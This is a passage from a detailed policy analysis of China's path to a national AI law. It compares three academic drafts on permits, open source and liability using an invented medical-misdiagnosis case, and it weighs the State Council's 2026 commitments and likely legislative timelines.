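The Scholars' Draft would use insurance to cover some of these losses. Zhao Jingwu told Global Times that the state should encourage AI insurance through policy incentives. Buying insurance, such as third-party liability cover, would be voluntary (Article 26). If an insured system harmed someone, the victim could claim directly from the insurer, and the party at fault would pay whatever the policy did not cover (Article 91).

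Insurers could also check a system's safety as far as the contract allowed and recommend improvements in writing. If the company neglected safety, they could raise its premium or cancel the policy (Article 44).

Insurance would help most when the company at fault is too small to pay. But such companies may also be the least likely to buy it, and the draft does not make it compulsory, even for critical AI. Insurers would also need a record of past losses to set prices, and they have little to go on for new kinds of AI.

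### Whether the draft favours industry

The drafters were open about wanting to help the industry. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》* (2024), a paper on what kind of AI law China needs, Zhang argued that the law should promote development and begin with general principles that lawmakers refine over time. Chapter II of the draft has 18 articles on state support, including shared computing power, public data and tax credits. Xu Xiaoben, another drafter, told Global Times that foreign companies would be welcome and would face no obligations beyond existing rules on foreign investment.

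AI Safety in China concluded that the draft favoured development more than the CASS version available at the time, while still showing concern about advanced AI. Article 93 is probably the best evidence of a tilt towards industry. Under it, companies that ran an effective compliance system, cooperated with investigators and corrected their mistakes could have administrative penalties reduced or cancelled. Developers and providers that also admitted guilt could receive similar leniency for crimes. The article has no exception for severe harm, though it would not cancel compensation owed to victims.

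Zhang defended such exemptions as a fair response to the cost of compliance, and denied that innovation should come at the expense of individual rights. The chapter on users' rights and the burden of proof for critical AI support that claim, since both would give people ways to challenge companies. Cheng called for simpler filing and other relief for small firms, but the draft mainly offers them computing power and data, with no general reduction in their duties.

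Some companies did not want a national AI law. MLex reported in November 2024 that industry leaders thought existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the rules on algorithms and generative AI, were sufficient for oversight. For them, even a law written largely to promote AI would impose duties they could otherwise avoid.

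## Where do the academic drafts disagree, and do lawmakers use such drafts?

The academic drafts disagree most about when the state should step in. The CASS Model Law would require companies to get permission before they start work on listed AI. Under the Scholars' Draft, the heaviest duties would mostly begin after the government identified a system as critical. A third proposal, which Zhejiang University released in September 2026, would test whether each system suits the task people give it. China's experience with data protection suggests that such drafts can indicate a law's broad scope many years ahead but are poor guides to its details.

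### The Zhejiang draft

Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three research institutes presented the Zhejiang draft in Hangzhou on 24 September. It has 99 articles in eight chapters, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The team cut the draft from 174 articles in five rounds over nearly six months, so it probably began shortly before the State Council's promise of May 2026. Its members visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries. They also did research for two proposed local regulations in Hangzhou, one on the AI industry.

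Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute, argues that China cannot move from scattered rules to a comprehensive law without a principle that connects its values to its regulatory tools. Sun's candidate is "capability–intelligence–task fit" (能—智—事适配). On this view, danger comes from a mismatch between three things, and not from the power of the machine alone:

- **Capability (能)** is how much a system can do by itself. The draft has four levels, from assisting people to acting autonomously. They depend on the system's access to tools, for example, and on whether it can change its digital or physical surroundings.
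- **Intelligence (智)** here means reliability for a particular purpose, which the drafters call "cognitive maturity". It also has four levels. Assessors would look at accuracy, the handling of unusual inputs, cybersecurity, and whether people can take over.
- **Task (事)** is the job and its possible effects, which may be low, ordinary or high. The level depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, and whether they could reverse it or obtain a remedy.

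The draft presumes a high impact for tasks in fields such as life and health, personal freedom, education, employment, the courts and public safety. Some uses of AI would be illegal whatever their level. Sun gives the example of a system that can work continuously but can't reliably recognise an abnormal situation. Using it where people's safety is at stake would be a mismatch, even if a fixed list put it in an acceptable category.

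The idea of fit is a good way to think about accidents, which the CASS Model Law's tests for its negative list cover poorly. It is much less useful for deliberate misuse, because a powerful model that reliably helps a criminal break into computers has all the capability and intelligence the task requires. The draft would have to deal with such cases through its bans and its requirement to control a system's behaviour.

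The scales could also become complicated, because four levels of capability, four of intelligence and three of impact make 48 combinations. Zhou Hui's objection to poorly defined risk levels applies fairly strongly here. Sun says both that the greatest possible harm should determine a system's grade and that the degree of fit should be the core of regulation. These criteria can conflict, since a surgical robot may suit its task very well and still be capable of killing a patient.

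Caixin's interviewees thought the draft addressed companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. That may be true of the procedures it removes. But the drafters also want companies to assess whether a specific version of a system is fit for a specific use and setting, and to reassess it when the system or task changes. For a small company that updates its product every few weeks, this could be more work than a single filing.

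### A missed diagnosis under the three drafts

An invented case shows where the proposals differ in practice. A Chinese company trains a general-purpose model and releases it as "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run it for free. A hospital supplier adapts it into a tool that reads lung scans. The tool misses a blood clot, the doctor accepts the result, and the patient goes home and suffers lasting harm.

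**Permits.** Under the CASS Model Law, the need for a permit would have depended on the negative list. If the national AI office had listed large general models, the company would have needed a permit before training its model. If the office had listed diagnostic tools, the supplier would have needed a permit before developing its tool, and would have had to display the permit number prominently on the product (Article 30 of version 1.0).

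If neither was on the list, the supplier would only have to file after launch. The company would probably have to file too, because offering a model to the public arguably makes it a provider. Version 2.0 would exempt providers with few users, but a company can't easily count the users of a model that people run on their own computers.

Neither business would need a new AI permit under the Scholars' Draft, although the supplier would still need the usual medical licences. Under the Zhejiang draft, medical diagnosis would count as a high-impact task. Sun described "graded admission" with different requirements at each level, so the supplier would face some of the stricter requirements. That could mean a permit or just an assessment that the tool has to pass.

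**Assessment.** The CASS draft would require both businesses to test for security before release and keep records that help investigators trace a fault. The company would also have the extra duties of a foundation model developer, such as setting up an outside supervisory body.

The Scholars' Draft would require the supplier to assess risks before launch. If the government had also identified the tool as critical AI, the supplier would have to register it and reassess it every year. The draft excludes "free and open-source AI", so the supplier would have none of these duties if its release qualified. It is uncertain whether it would, because the draft doesn't define open source and many companies publish a model's weights without the training data or code.

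The exclusion might also leave the supplier to explain the weaknesses of a model it did not train. Article 33 of the Scholars' Draft would require the supplier to explain the tool's limits and risks to users, with the developer's help, but an excluded developer would have no duty to help.

Under the Zhejiang draft, the important assessment would be of the finished tool in the hospital. Sun uses the example of medical imaging, where AI can analyse large numbers of scans quickly but its reasoning is limited in difficult cases, so handing those over to it entirely would not suit its abilities. Sun would give a system that performs poorly simpler work rather than scrap it. The same tool might therefore be acceptable for sorting routine scans but not for diagnosing rare conditions.

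That is more precise than putting all diagnostic AI in one category, but a hospital may not know which cases are difficult until someone has examined them. The scan with the missed clot could have looked routine. It is also hard to see how assessors would grade the general model before anyone had chosen a task for it.

Under Article 34 of the CASS Model Law, the company would have to warn other providers and suspend its model if the model had caused the error. With an open-weight model, the company could remove the download page but could not recall existing copies, and it might not know who had them. The article seems written for companies that run their models on their own servers.

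The drafts also differ on whether the patient could ask for an explanation of what went wrong. Article 36 of the CASS Model Law gives this right to "users", and the user here is arguably the hospital. The equivalent article in the Scholars' Draft covers anyone whose interests the AI may significantly affect, so the patient could ask the supplier directly. The explanation could matter a great deal in court, because the patient would otherwise have little evidence about the tool.

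**Liability.** The Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, provides a baseline. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained to the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that liability under the opinion depends on fault. He added that open-source developers can be exempt because they give their work away and can't control what others do with it.

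The patient would therefore normally have to show that the supplier or the hospital was at fault, and the company would have a good chance of avoiding liability. If both were at fault, a court could divide the loss between them. Under the opinion, courts should divide liability for accidents involving assisted driving according to each party's responsibility, or equally if they can't determine it. According to Shen, this follows Article 1172 of the Civil Code, a general rule that isn't limited to cars.

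The patient would be in the strongest position under version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law. The supplier and the company could both be liable for failing in their duties, unless they proved they were not at fault. The later versions are more favorable to the company because they include relief for open-source AI. The hospital's liability would depend mainly on ordinary medical negligence law.

The Scholars' Draft would require the supplier to disprove fault only if the tool was critical AI. If that classification depends on a government decision, two patients harmed by the same tool, one before the decision and one after, could face different burdens of proof.

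The company would not share liability if its model were open source. Article 19 encourages open-source developers to allocate responsibility by agreement, but a licence between the company and the supplier would not bind the patient.

The result is least certain under the Zhejiang draft. Sun wants the fit between a tool and its task to guide liability as well as regulation. A supplier that sold the tool for work beyond its tested reliability would then look clearly at fault, as would a hospital that used it for such work against instructions. But Sun told Red Star News that the questions still needing the most work were how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how assessments relate to existing liability rules.

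The last of these could decide the patient's case. If a favorable assessment protected the supplier from liability, the patient could lose because the assessor had made a mistake. If it gave no protection, companies would get less legal certainty from testing.

In all three drafts, the supplier is the most likely to pay, because it chose the medical use and sold the tool. The drafts differ more on what the patient has to prove and whether the model's maker also has to pay.

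| Subject | CASS Model Law | Scholars' Draft | Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | One national AI office | Existing ministries, with a coordination mechanism | No details in press reports |
| Permits | Required for AI on a negative list | No new general permit; existing licences remain | Graded admission, based on fit and possible harm |
| Open source | Support and conditional relief from liability since version 2.0 | Free and open-source AI mostly outside the law | No details in press reports |
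| Copyright | Training of open-source models allowed unless creators opt out (version 3.0) | Training allowed without payment under three conditions | Covers training on works without permission; rule not reported |
| Liability | Company must prove it was not at fault (version 1.0); safe harbour in version 3.0 | Provider must prove this only for critical AI | Fit should guide liability; link to existing rules unsettled |

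The drafters' choice on open source has become more important since 2024 because the court and some local governments have also taken positions. In August 2026, Hangzhou published a draft regulation on its AI industry, written by the city's planning agency. According to the local newspaper 每日商报, it is the first in China with a separate chapter on open source, covering communities, foundations, licences and compliance certificates. It also includes a liability exemption for open-source data and would cautiously widen the fair use of copyrighted works in training.

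The Zhejiang team has researched Hangzhou's regulations, so its members probably know these ideas well. That research doesn't show that they put the same rules in their national draft, or that the city took its rules from the team.

### How well did scholars predict the data protection law?

The Personal Information Protection Law shows that an academic draft, even one commissioned by the government, does not mean legislation is near. A team led by Zhou Hanhua at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences began work in 2003 on a commission from the State Council's office for information technology. The team published its draft in 2006, and the Standing Committee passed the law 15 years later, in August 2021.

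Zhou's team wanted one statute on personal information to cover both government bodies and businesses, and the law China eventually passed in 2021 has that scope. Its structure differs from the draft's, which had separate chapters for the two groups. The law applies mostly common rules to both and has a short section on state bodies.

The 2006 draft was a much worse guide to who would enforce the 2021 law and what companies would have to do. The Cyberspace Administration, which coordinates enforcement, did not exist in 2006, and the team did not have today's internet platforms to regulate. The 2021 law gives the largest platforms special duties and bans unreasonable price differences set by automated systems. Both rules respond to business practices that became widespread after 2006.

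This is only one case, and an old one by the standards of AI policy. The AI drafters started after the State Council had listed a bill, and they know which agencies are likely to be involved, so their proposals could easily age better than the 2006 draft. But they face the same difficulty with technology and have had to revise their work quickly. The CASS team, for example, rewrote its treatment of open source within eight months of its first version.

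There is another reason for caution in judging the drafters' influence, which is that they borrowed a lot from the 2021 law themselves:

- The CASS Model Law's special duties for foundation model developers closely follow Article 58 of the data law, on large platforms, including the independent supervisory body and the social responsibility reports.
- Article 66 of the CASS Model Law puts the burden of proof on the company, as Article 69 of the data law does.
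- The maximum fine in the Scholars' Draft, 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, is the same as in the data law.
- The right to an explanation, and to refuse a decision made by AI alone, is already in Article 24 of the data law for automated decisions that greatly affect a person. The Scholars' Draft adds a right to have people take part in a new decision.

If an official AI bill contains any of these rules, its drafters may have copied them from existing law. Counting the articles that match the academic drafts would therefore exaggerate the scholars' influence.

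More distinctive ideas would be better evidence of a draft's influence. A negative list with permits for AI development would point to the CASS team, although China already uses negative lists in other fields, such as foreign investment. A requirement to register critical AI within seven working days of notice would point to the Scholars' Draft. The three-part test of capability, intelligence and task would be the clearest sign, because it is unusual and closely associated with Sun's team.

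The exemption for open-source developers is the most likely example so far of an academic idea reaching an official document. Shen's explanation of the court's position closely matches Han Xuzhi's defence of the exemption in the 2024 journal forum. The judges may have taken the argument from the scholars, but they could also have reached it independently, since it is fairly obvious and the government wanted to encourage open-source AI anyway.

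All three groups have had some contact with the government, and MLex reported that some of the CASS drafters advised it on AI legislation. These contacts make it more likely that officials have read the drafts. But officials may follow an adviser on one article and ignore them on the rest, and ministries may consult scholars who disagree with each other, as members of these groups do on permits and the regulator.

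Officials have not publicly chosen between the academic drafts. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law. In Caixin's report, Wang said the government would draw systematically on China's experience of governing AI, and did not mention an academic draft. This omission is only weak evidence that the drafts lack influence, because Chinese officials can use a scholar's idea without giving credit. But Wang's remark about experience suggests that the rules already in force will be at least as important a source for an official text as the academic drafts.

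## What did the government commit to in May 2026?

In its legislative plan of 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The plan did not list an AI bill, name a ministry to draft one or set a date. The Standing Committee published its own plan the same day and kept AI among the preparatory projects, without a title, as it had since 2024. The State Council's promise made it clearer what kind of law the government wants, but it didn't oblige anyone to submit a bill.

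### From research to acceleration

The 2025 amendment that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law also dealt with penalties, the general principles of cybersecurity, and consistency with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, mentions AI far more often than the previous plan did, which gave lawmakers more reason to act. Standing Committee chair Zhao Leji promised the full NPC on 9 March that the year's lawmaking would focus on carrying out the plan (Zhao, 2026, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*).

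Zhao named 32 laws that the committee would write or revise. AI came after them, in a promise to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". The committee had made much the same promise a year earlier. Research was a lower commitment than a place among the named laws. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that by 6 November, legislators had passed three of the new laws Zhao had named, on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, and Antarctic activities.

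On 12 March, Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate research on AI legislation. According to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), He Rong was more definite about airspace, and promised to introduce regulations on its management that year. Two months later, the State Council listed those regulations only as a preparatory project, below the top tier, even though the minister had given a date.

### What the State Council wrote

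The State Council makes two commitments on AI in the preface to its plan, both quoted in Chinese by Legal Daily. First, it promises to improve the governance of AI and "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). Second, it promises to speed up improvements to narrower rules on the things all AI depends on (data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security) and on the most important uses of AI.

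English versions differ in ways that affect the meaning. The translation by China IP Law Update applies "accelerated" only to the comprehensive legislation, which makes the narrower rules look less urgent, but the State Council used the same Chinese verb for both. The translation also has "intellectual property rights" where MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) has "data property rights". The Chinese term, 产权, means "property rights" and could include either.

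The State Council thus committed to working on a general law and on narrower rules at the same time, without ranking them. This fits the gradual approach that Wang Hongyu of the legislature's legal staff described in 2024. It also makes the promise hard to test, because the State Council could fairly say it had sped up AI legislation if ministries issued several new rules on data and algorithms but made no progress on a general law.

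"Comprehensive legislation" could mean a State Council regulation, though it most naturally means a single statute. The plan covers both bills and the State Council's own regulations, and both count as legislation. In 2025 the State Council promised legislative work on outbound investment in the same words as for AI, and listed neither in the annex. The 2026 annex listed outbound investment as a State Council regulation rather than a bill, with the Justice Ministry, the planning agency and the commerce ministry as drafters.

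A promise in the main text can therefore become a definite project within a year, and that project may produce a regulation instead of a law. A regulation seems less likely for AI because it would rank below the Cybersecurity Law and the data laws that a general AI law would have to fit with.

### No AI bill in the annex

AI is not in any of the annex's lists of bills and regulations, including the preparatory ones.

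A bill can be missing from these lists because it has already gone to the legislature. China IP Law Update, for example, first pointed out that the Trademark Law was missing, then added a correction that the revision was in the Standing Committee's plan. This doesn't explain the absence of an AI law, since none of the titled bills in the Standing Committee's plan is one.

The annex does include projects related to the second half of the promise. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law deals with an important use of AI. The State Council also planned regulations on supply-chain security and a revision of the rules on internet information services. A cybercrime law, regulations on the classified protection of cybersecurity and changes to the rules implementing the Copyright Law were all preparatory projects.

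The State Council did not link these projects to AI, and many of them would probably have been in the plan anyway. The Justice Ministry, for example, had already led the drafting of the supply-chain regulations by late May. No project in the annex has data, computing power or algorithms in its title, although these are the first three subjects in the State Council's promise.

The State Council could still submit an AI bill without changing its plan. The last part of the annex allows projects "urgently needed" to develop "new productive forces", a Party term for technology-led growth. AI would easily fit that description, but so would many other subjects.

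### The Standing Committee's more cautious wording

The Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists four subjects without bill titles: the tax and fiscal system, support for agriculture, cyberbullying and, last, AI. The committee told "the relevant parties", which it did not name, to get on with research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草工作), and said it would schedule reviews "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议).

The committee promised to accelerate legislation on finance. It named two finance laws to write and two to revise, and put all four on its lists for review that year. For AI, it neither promised to accelerate legislation nor named a specific law.

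This was probably deliberate. The committee's leaders revised the plan on 20 April, after Zhao and He Rong had spoken and three weeks before publication, so they could have moved AI up. The Justice Ministry also has to coordinate the State Council's plan with the Standing Committee's. The simplest explanation for the different wording is that the State Council wanted faster work on AI, but neither body expected to have a bill ready in 2026.

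However, a preparatory project can move quickly. On 29 July, 11 weeks after the plans came out, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers abuse involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The Standing Committee's plan had listed cyberbullying next to AI, also without a title, and the State Council's annex hadn't included it.

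The Standing Committee's plan also listed the revision of the Lawyers Law as preparatory, but legislators were reviewing it by late August, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The State Council had listed that bill for submission and named the Justice Ministry as its drafter.

These cases show that AI's low place in the plans would not have held back a finished text. Neither is a close match for AI, since cyberbullying is a much narrower subject and the Lawyers Law already existed. Cyberbullying had a public draft by the end of July and AI did not, which is better evidence of how far work on an AI law had progressed than the wording of either plan.

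### Which words were new

In 2025 the State Council had promised to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". In 2026 it added "accelerate" and "comprehensive", dropped "work", and kept "healthy development", which the Standing Committee had used since September 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill title in the State Council's plan | Draft AI law | Draft AI law | None | None |
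| Place in that plan | Preparatory bills | Preparatory bills | Main text | Preface |
| What the State Council promised | To prepare the bill for submission | To prepare the bill for submission | To advance legislative work | To accelerate comprehensive legislation |
| AI in the Standing Committee's yearly plan | Not listed | Preparatory, no title | Preparatory, no title | Preparatory, no title |

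"Accelerate" was new to the State Council's plan, but Xi Jinping had already called for faster work on AI laws and regulations in April 2025. The government has never published a schedule for an AI law, so outsiders can't tell whether the work has sped up.

"Comprehensive" is the more important addition. The 2025 wording left open whether the government wanted a single law or only amendments to existing ones, and the legal directory Chambers read it as a move away from a standalone law. That reading is much harder to defend after May 2026, because a few more articles in the Cybersecurity Law could count as legislation on AI's healthy development but hardly as comprehensive legislation.

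The State Council did not bring back the bill's title, though. The title had always been a weak commitment, and the State Council had announced it "quietly", as DigiChina put it. But outsiders can easily check whether a title appears in each new annex, which is how they noticed a change in 2025. The government can reword a sentence in a preface every year without anyone being sure what the change means.

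### What officials said afterwards

On 27 May, 16 days after the plans came out, Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng said the government would "accelerate the research and advancement" (加快研究推进) of comprehensive AI legislation, according to the state television report carried by Huanqiu. Wu's wording restored research to the commitment. English-language readers could easily miss this change, because MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported only that the ministry would speed up legislation.

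Wu used firmer verbs for most other work planned for 2026. The government would "formulate" regulations on the national market and "amend" the Customs Law. Only legislation on AI and the low-altitude economy was still being researched and advanced. Wu's ministry drafts the State Council's plan, so Wu's wording is probably the best official guide to what the State Council meant by "accelerate".

The Supreme People's Court moved faster. MLex reported in the same article that the court was planning rules for judging AI cases, and the court issued its opinion on AI disputes on 7 September.

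Legal Daily published its interview with the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng in early July, seven weeks after the State Council's promise. In it, Zhi defended writing sector rules first and a unified law later. He is not a government spokesman, but Legal Daily is an official newspaper. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, said in its introduction that China intended to accelerate legislation to improve AI governance, without using the word "comprehensive".

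The name "AI law" returned on 31 July, when Jiang Yi, spokesman for the planning agency, said at a press conference on the economy that the agency would speed up the legislative process for such a law, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) put the name in 《》, the marks Chinese uses for the titles of laws and books.

Jiang may simply have used "AI law" as shorthand, since the title marks appear only in IT之家's headline and Securities Times wrote the name without them. Announcing a titled bill would have been a significant change. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) uses "AI law" in its headline but the vaguer "artificial intelligence legislation" in its text. Neither Chinese report mentions a date or a draft.

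Statements became more frequent in the autumn. On 2 November, Beijing News' *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026) reported that Yang Xiangbin, who heads the Justice Ministry's bureau for public legal services, had told a conference on international commercial law that China should advance AI-related legislation and a law on judicial assistance in international civil and commercial cases. The State Council's plan already listed the judicial assistance law by title as a preparatory bill, so that law was formally ahead of the AI law.

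The next day, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, used another new term when promising to speed up "foundational and comprehensive" (基础性综合性) legislation, according to Caixin. Wang also promised to build the "four beams and eight pillars" (a common expression for a main framework) of China's system of AI law, and repeated the promise of faster rules on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses.

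"Foundational" suggests a law that sets basic principles for other AI rules to follow. The label may also affect who drafts the law, because the legislature can organise the drafting of comprehensive or fundamental laws itself, and officials have now described the AI law as both. The wording could be a coincidence, and no official has said that the legislature will take over the drafting.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they promised to do | Object |
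|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, Standing Committee | Strengthen research | Legislation on AI and other fields |
| 12 March | He Rong, Justice Ministry | Accelerate research | AI legislation |
| 11 May | State Council | Accelerate | Comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development |
| 27 May | Wu Zeng, Justice Ministry | Accelerate research and advancement | Comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development |
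| 31 July | Jiang Yi, planning agency | Accelerate the legislative process | AI law |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, planning agency | Accelerate | Foundational and comprehensive AI legislation |

Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ratified a treaty to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The treaty does nothing to fill the gap in domestic AI law.

### A real step up or a restatement?

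The argument that the government's commitment became stronger rests mainly on the word "comprehensive" and on what followed. The Party's leadership approved the State Council's plan, so the word was not one ministry's idea. The planning agency then repeated the promise twice in about three months, without the Justice Ministry's qualification about research. In 2025, by contrast, the State Council's main follow-up was to repeat almost the same loose phrase in its AI Plus policy.

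But the promise lacks almost everything that would make it binding. The Standing Committee did not change AI's position, and the Justice Ministry was still talking about research at the end of May. Xinhua's official English summary of the two plans covered road traffic, childcare and even judicial offices but left out AI. The omission is weak evidence, since the summary mostly covers projects with titles and the 2023 and 2024 summaries left out AI too.

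In May 2026, the government appears to have changed its stated aims much more than its commitments. It signalled that it wanted a general AI law, after the main uncertainty in 2025 had been whether China would have one at all. But the project's formal status was still lower than in 2024, when the proposed law at least had a title.

The planning agency's role is harder to interpret. It may be helping to write the law, which would explain why its officials speak about it so readily. Or they may just be describing general government policy, since both officials spoke at press conferences on the economy and the five-year plan. The Justice Ministry's statements are the safer guide until the government names a drafter.

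## How soon could an AI law pass?

China could pass an AI law by the end of 2027, but only if a bill had its first reading by about August that year and then moved unusually fast. It is more likely to pass one in 2028 or 2029, and it could easily take longer. The Standing Committee had not reviewed an AI bill by the end of its session on 6 November 2026. Fewer than half of the preparatory bills in the State Council's 2023 plan, where the AI law first appeared, have since become law.

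### What happened to the preparatory bills of 2023

The 34 preparatory bills make a natural comparison group because the State Council gave all of them the same status on the same day. Three and a half years later, in early December 2026, they had reached very different stages:

| Position | Number of bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 15 | 44% |
| Under review by the Standing Committee | 5 | 15% |
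| Still planned, with no first reading | 13 | 38% |
| Gone from the plans | 1 | 3% |

Only two of the 15 passed in 2024, the amendments to the accounting and statistics laws. Seven followed in 2025. Legislators adopted the four on hazardous chemicals, fisheries, civil aviation and foreign trade on a single day in December, according to China Daily's *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2025). The other six passed between March and August 2026, including new laws on healthcare security and farmland, according to Xinhua.

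The count of 15 includes the Lawyers Law, which is slightly generous. The State Council had planned a full revision, but the legislature passed a narrower amendment in August. NPC Observer thought the bill's main purpose was to make permanent a pilot scheme for Hong Kong and Macao lawyers who practise in nearby mainland cities. Without that law, the share falls to 41%.

The five bills under review cover the central bank, banking supervision, tax collection, road traffic, and fire and rescue personnel. Of the 13 still waiting, the State Council planned to submit three in 2026, on teachers, customs and the management of government offices. Another nine were still at the preparatory stage. The remaining bill is the AI law, the only one of the 13 without a title. The bill that disappeared is the amendment on animal and plant quarantine.

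All 17 bills that the State Council planned to submit in 2023 have now passed. Eleven had passed by the end of 2024, compared with only two of the 34 preparatory bills. The last to pass was the Social Assistance Law. In September 2026, a Standing Committee spokesman counted it among the year's new laws, according to 中国网, a state news site. Bills in the top tier have therefore been very likely to pass, but not necessarily soon.

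In the preparatory group, new laws passed at almost the same rate as changes to existing ones. Five of the 12 new laws passed, or 42%, compared with 10 of the 22 revisions and amendments, or 45%.

The year 2026 is a closer comparison for the AI law's current position. At the start of the year, 20 of the 34 bills had not yet had a first reading. Six of the 20 had one by November, and two of those six passed, both amendments to existing laws, on accountants and lawyers. Only one of the six was a new law, on fire and rescue personnel. The State Council's 2026 plan listed ten projects only as preparatory bills or, in AI's case, without a title, and none of them had a first reading.

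If 2027 went the same way, an AI bill would have about a 30% chance of a first reading that year and a much smaller chance of passing. The recent promises to speed up the work are a reason to raise these estimates, but the lack of a public draft or a named drafting ministry is a reason to lower them.

These are rough figures from a small sample. Some of the bills, such as those on the central bank and banking supervision, moved together because they belong to the same reform. The yearly plans come out in May, when officials already know which bills are nearly ready, so a bill's high place in a plan is partly a result of its progress.

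### How long comparable laws took

The time between a law's first listing and its passage varies much more than the time it spends in the legislature. Each law's timeline in the table starts at an early public commitment, although officials had often begun work before that.

| Law | Early commitment | First reading | Passage | Time from first reading to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | Five-year plan, September 2018 | June 2020 | June 2021 | Just over 11 months |
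| Personal Information Protection Law | Five-year plan, September 2018 | October 2020 | August 2021 | 10 months |
| Private Economy Promotion Law | Party decision, July 2024 | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |
| Finance Law | Party decision, July 2024 | June 2026 | Not yet | At least 6 months |
| Telecommunications Law | State Council plan, June 2023, and earlier plans | None | Not yet | Not applicable |

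The two data laws are probably the best guide to how long an AI law would ordinarily take. Both are broad statutes on digital technology that affect many industries and several regulators. The Standing Committee put them in the top category of its 2018 five-year legislative plan, and each passed almost three years later. The legislature's own legal staff led the drafting, which took about two of those years.

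**The Private Economy Promotion Law** shows how quickly China can pass a law when the Party leadership wants it. According to Changhao's *Year in Review*, the Standing Committee reviewed it at three consecutive sessions and, unusually, did not ask for public comment on the second draft. The law also had less to settle than an AI law might. Changhao quotes the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, who found "little new in terms of substantive legal requirements" in it and considered it mainly a political statement. An AI law of general principles could pass as quickly, but one that created permits, a regulator and new liability rules would give ministries and companies far more to argue about.

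A bill on cross-border corruption passed even faster in 2026. The National Supervisory Commission, the state anti-corruption agency, submitted it for the session that opened on 25 August, and Xinhua reported its passage on 6 November, about ten weeks later, after two readings. The law is a poor model for an AI law because it mostly concerns work that one powerful agency leads.

The Finance Law is a more useful comparison because, like AI, it was once a legislative subject with no named law. It gained a title in May 2025, and legislators first took it up 13 months later, on 23 June 2026, according to 每日经济新闻. A second reading followed in November. The revised text had more on consumer protection, online marketing and cross-border supervision, according to People's Daily. If the law passes at a third reading in late December, the legislative stage will have taken six months.

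The Telecommunications Law shows that a listed bill can wait for years without passing. It was a preparatory bill in 2023 and again in the State Council's 2026 plan, as translated by China IP Law Update. Meanwhile, the industry has operated under regulations that the State Council issued in 2000. AI companies also already have rules to follow, so the government could delay an AI law for years without leaving the industry unregulated.

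Once a bill reaches the legislature, its length and complexity do not seem to be the main obstacle. By Changhao's count, the new environmental code absorbed ten statutes in full and parts of about two dozen others. The Standing Committee first reviewed it in April 2025, and the full NPC passed it about eleven months later, in March 2026. The Civil Code took almost two years. For an AI law, the larger uncertainty is how long ministries will need to agree on a text.

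### If the first reading comes in 2027

The Standing Committee met six times in 2025. In 2026 it met in late February, April, June, August and early November, and it usually meets again in late December. The next table gives two estimates, based on a similar calendar, of when the law could pass after each first reading. The faster estimate is based on three readings at consecutive sessions, as with the Private Economy Promotion Law. The slower one is a range based on NPC Observer's estimate of 6 to 14 months for most bills.

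| First reading | Passage at the fast pace | Passage at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | August 2027 | October 2027 to June 2028 |
| June 2027 | October or November 2027 | December 2027 to August 2028 |
| August 2027 | December 2027 | February to October 2028 |
| October or November 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 to January 2029 |
| December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2028 to February 2029 |

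An AI law could thus plausibly pass in about August 2027 at the earliest. A first reading in February 2027 could in theory allow an earlier date, but the February session is short and mostly prepares for the full NPC in March. At the pace of the two data laws, a bill introduced in April 2027 would not pass until early 2028.

A first reading in April 2027 would need a nearly finished draft now. The State Council approved the central bank bill about a month before its first reading. Ministries published the finance bill three months before its first reading and the private economy bill about ten weeks before. With similar timing, an AI bill due for a first reading in late April would be published between late January and mid-February. The ministries could skip publication, so an April reading would be less likely, but still possible, if no draft appeared in February.

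There was little sign of such a draft in the autumn. Vice Justice Minister Li Mingzheng did not mention an AI bill in the September progress report that 齐 covered. Li gave examples rather than a complete list, but a finished AI bill would have been an obvious example to include.

A published draft doesn't guarantee a quick first reading either. The cyberbullying bill, which is much narrower than an AI law would be, was published in July. According to Xinhua, the Standing Committee's leaders didn't include it in the agenda they proposed for August or for November, so it was still waiting for a first reading more than three months after publication.

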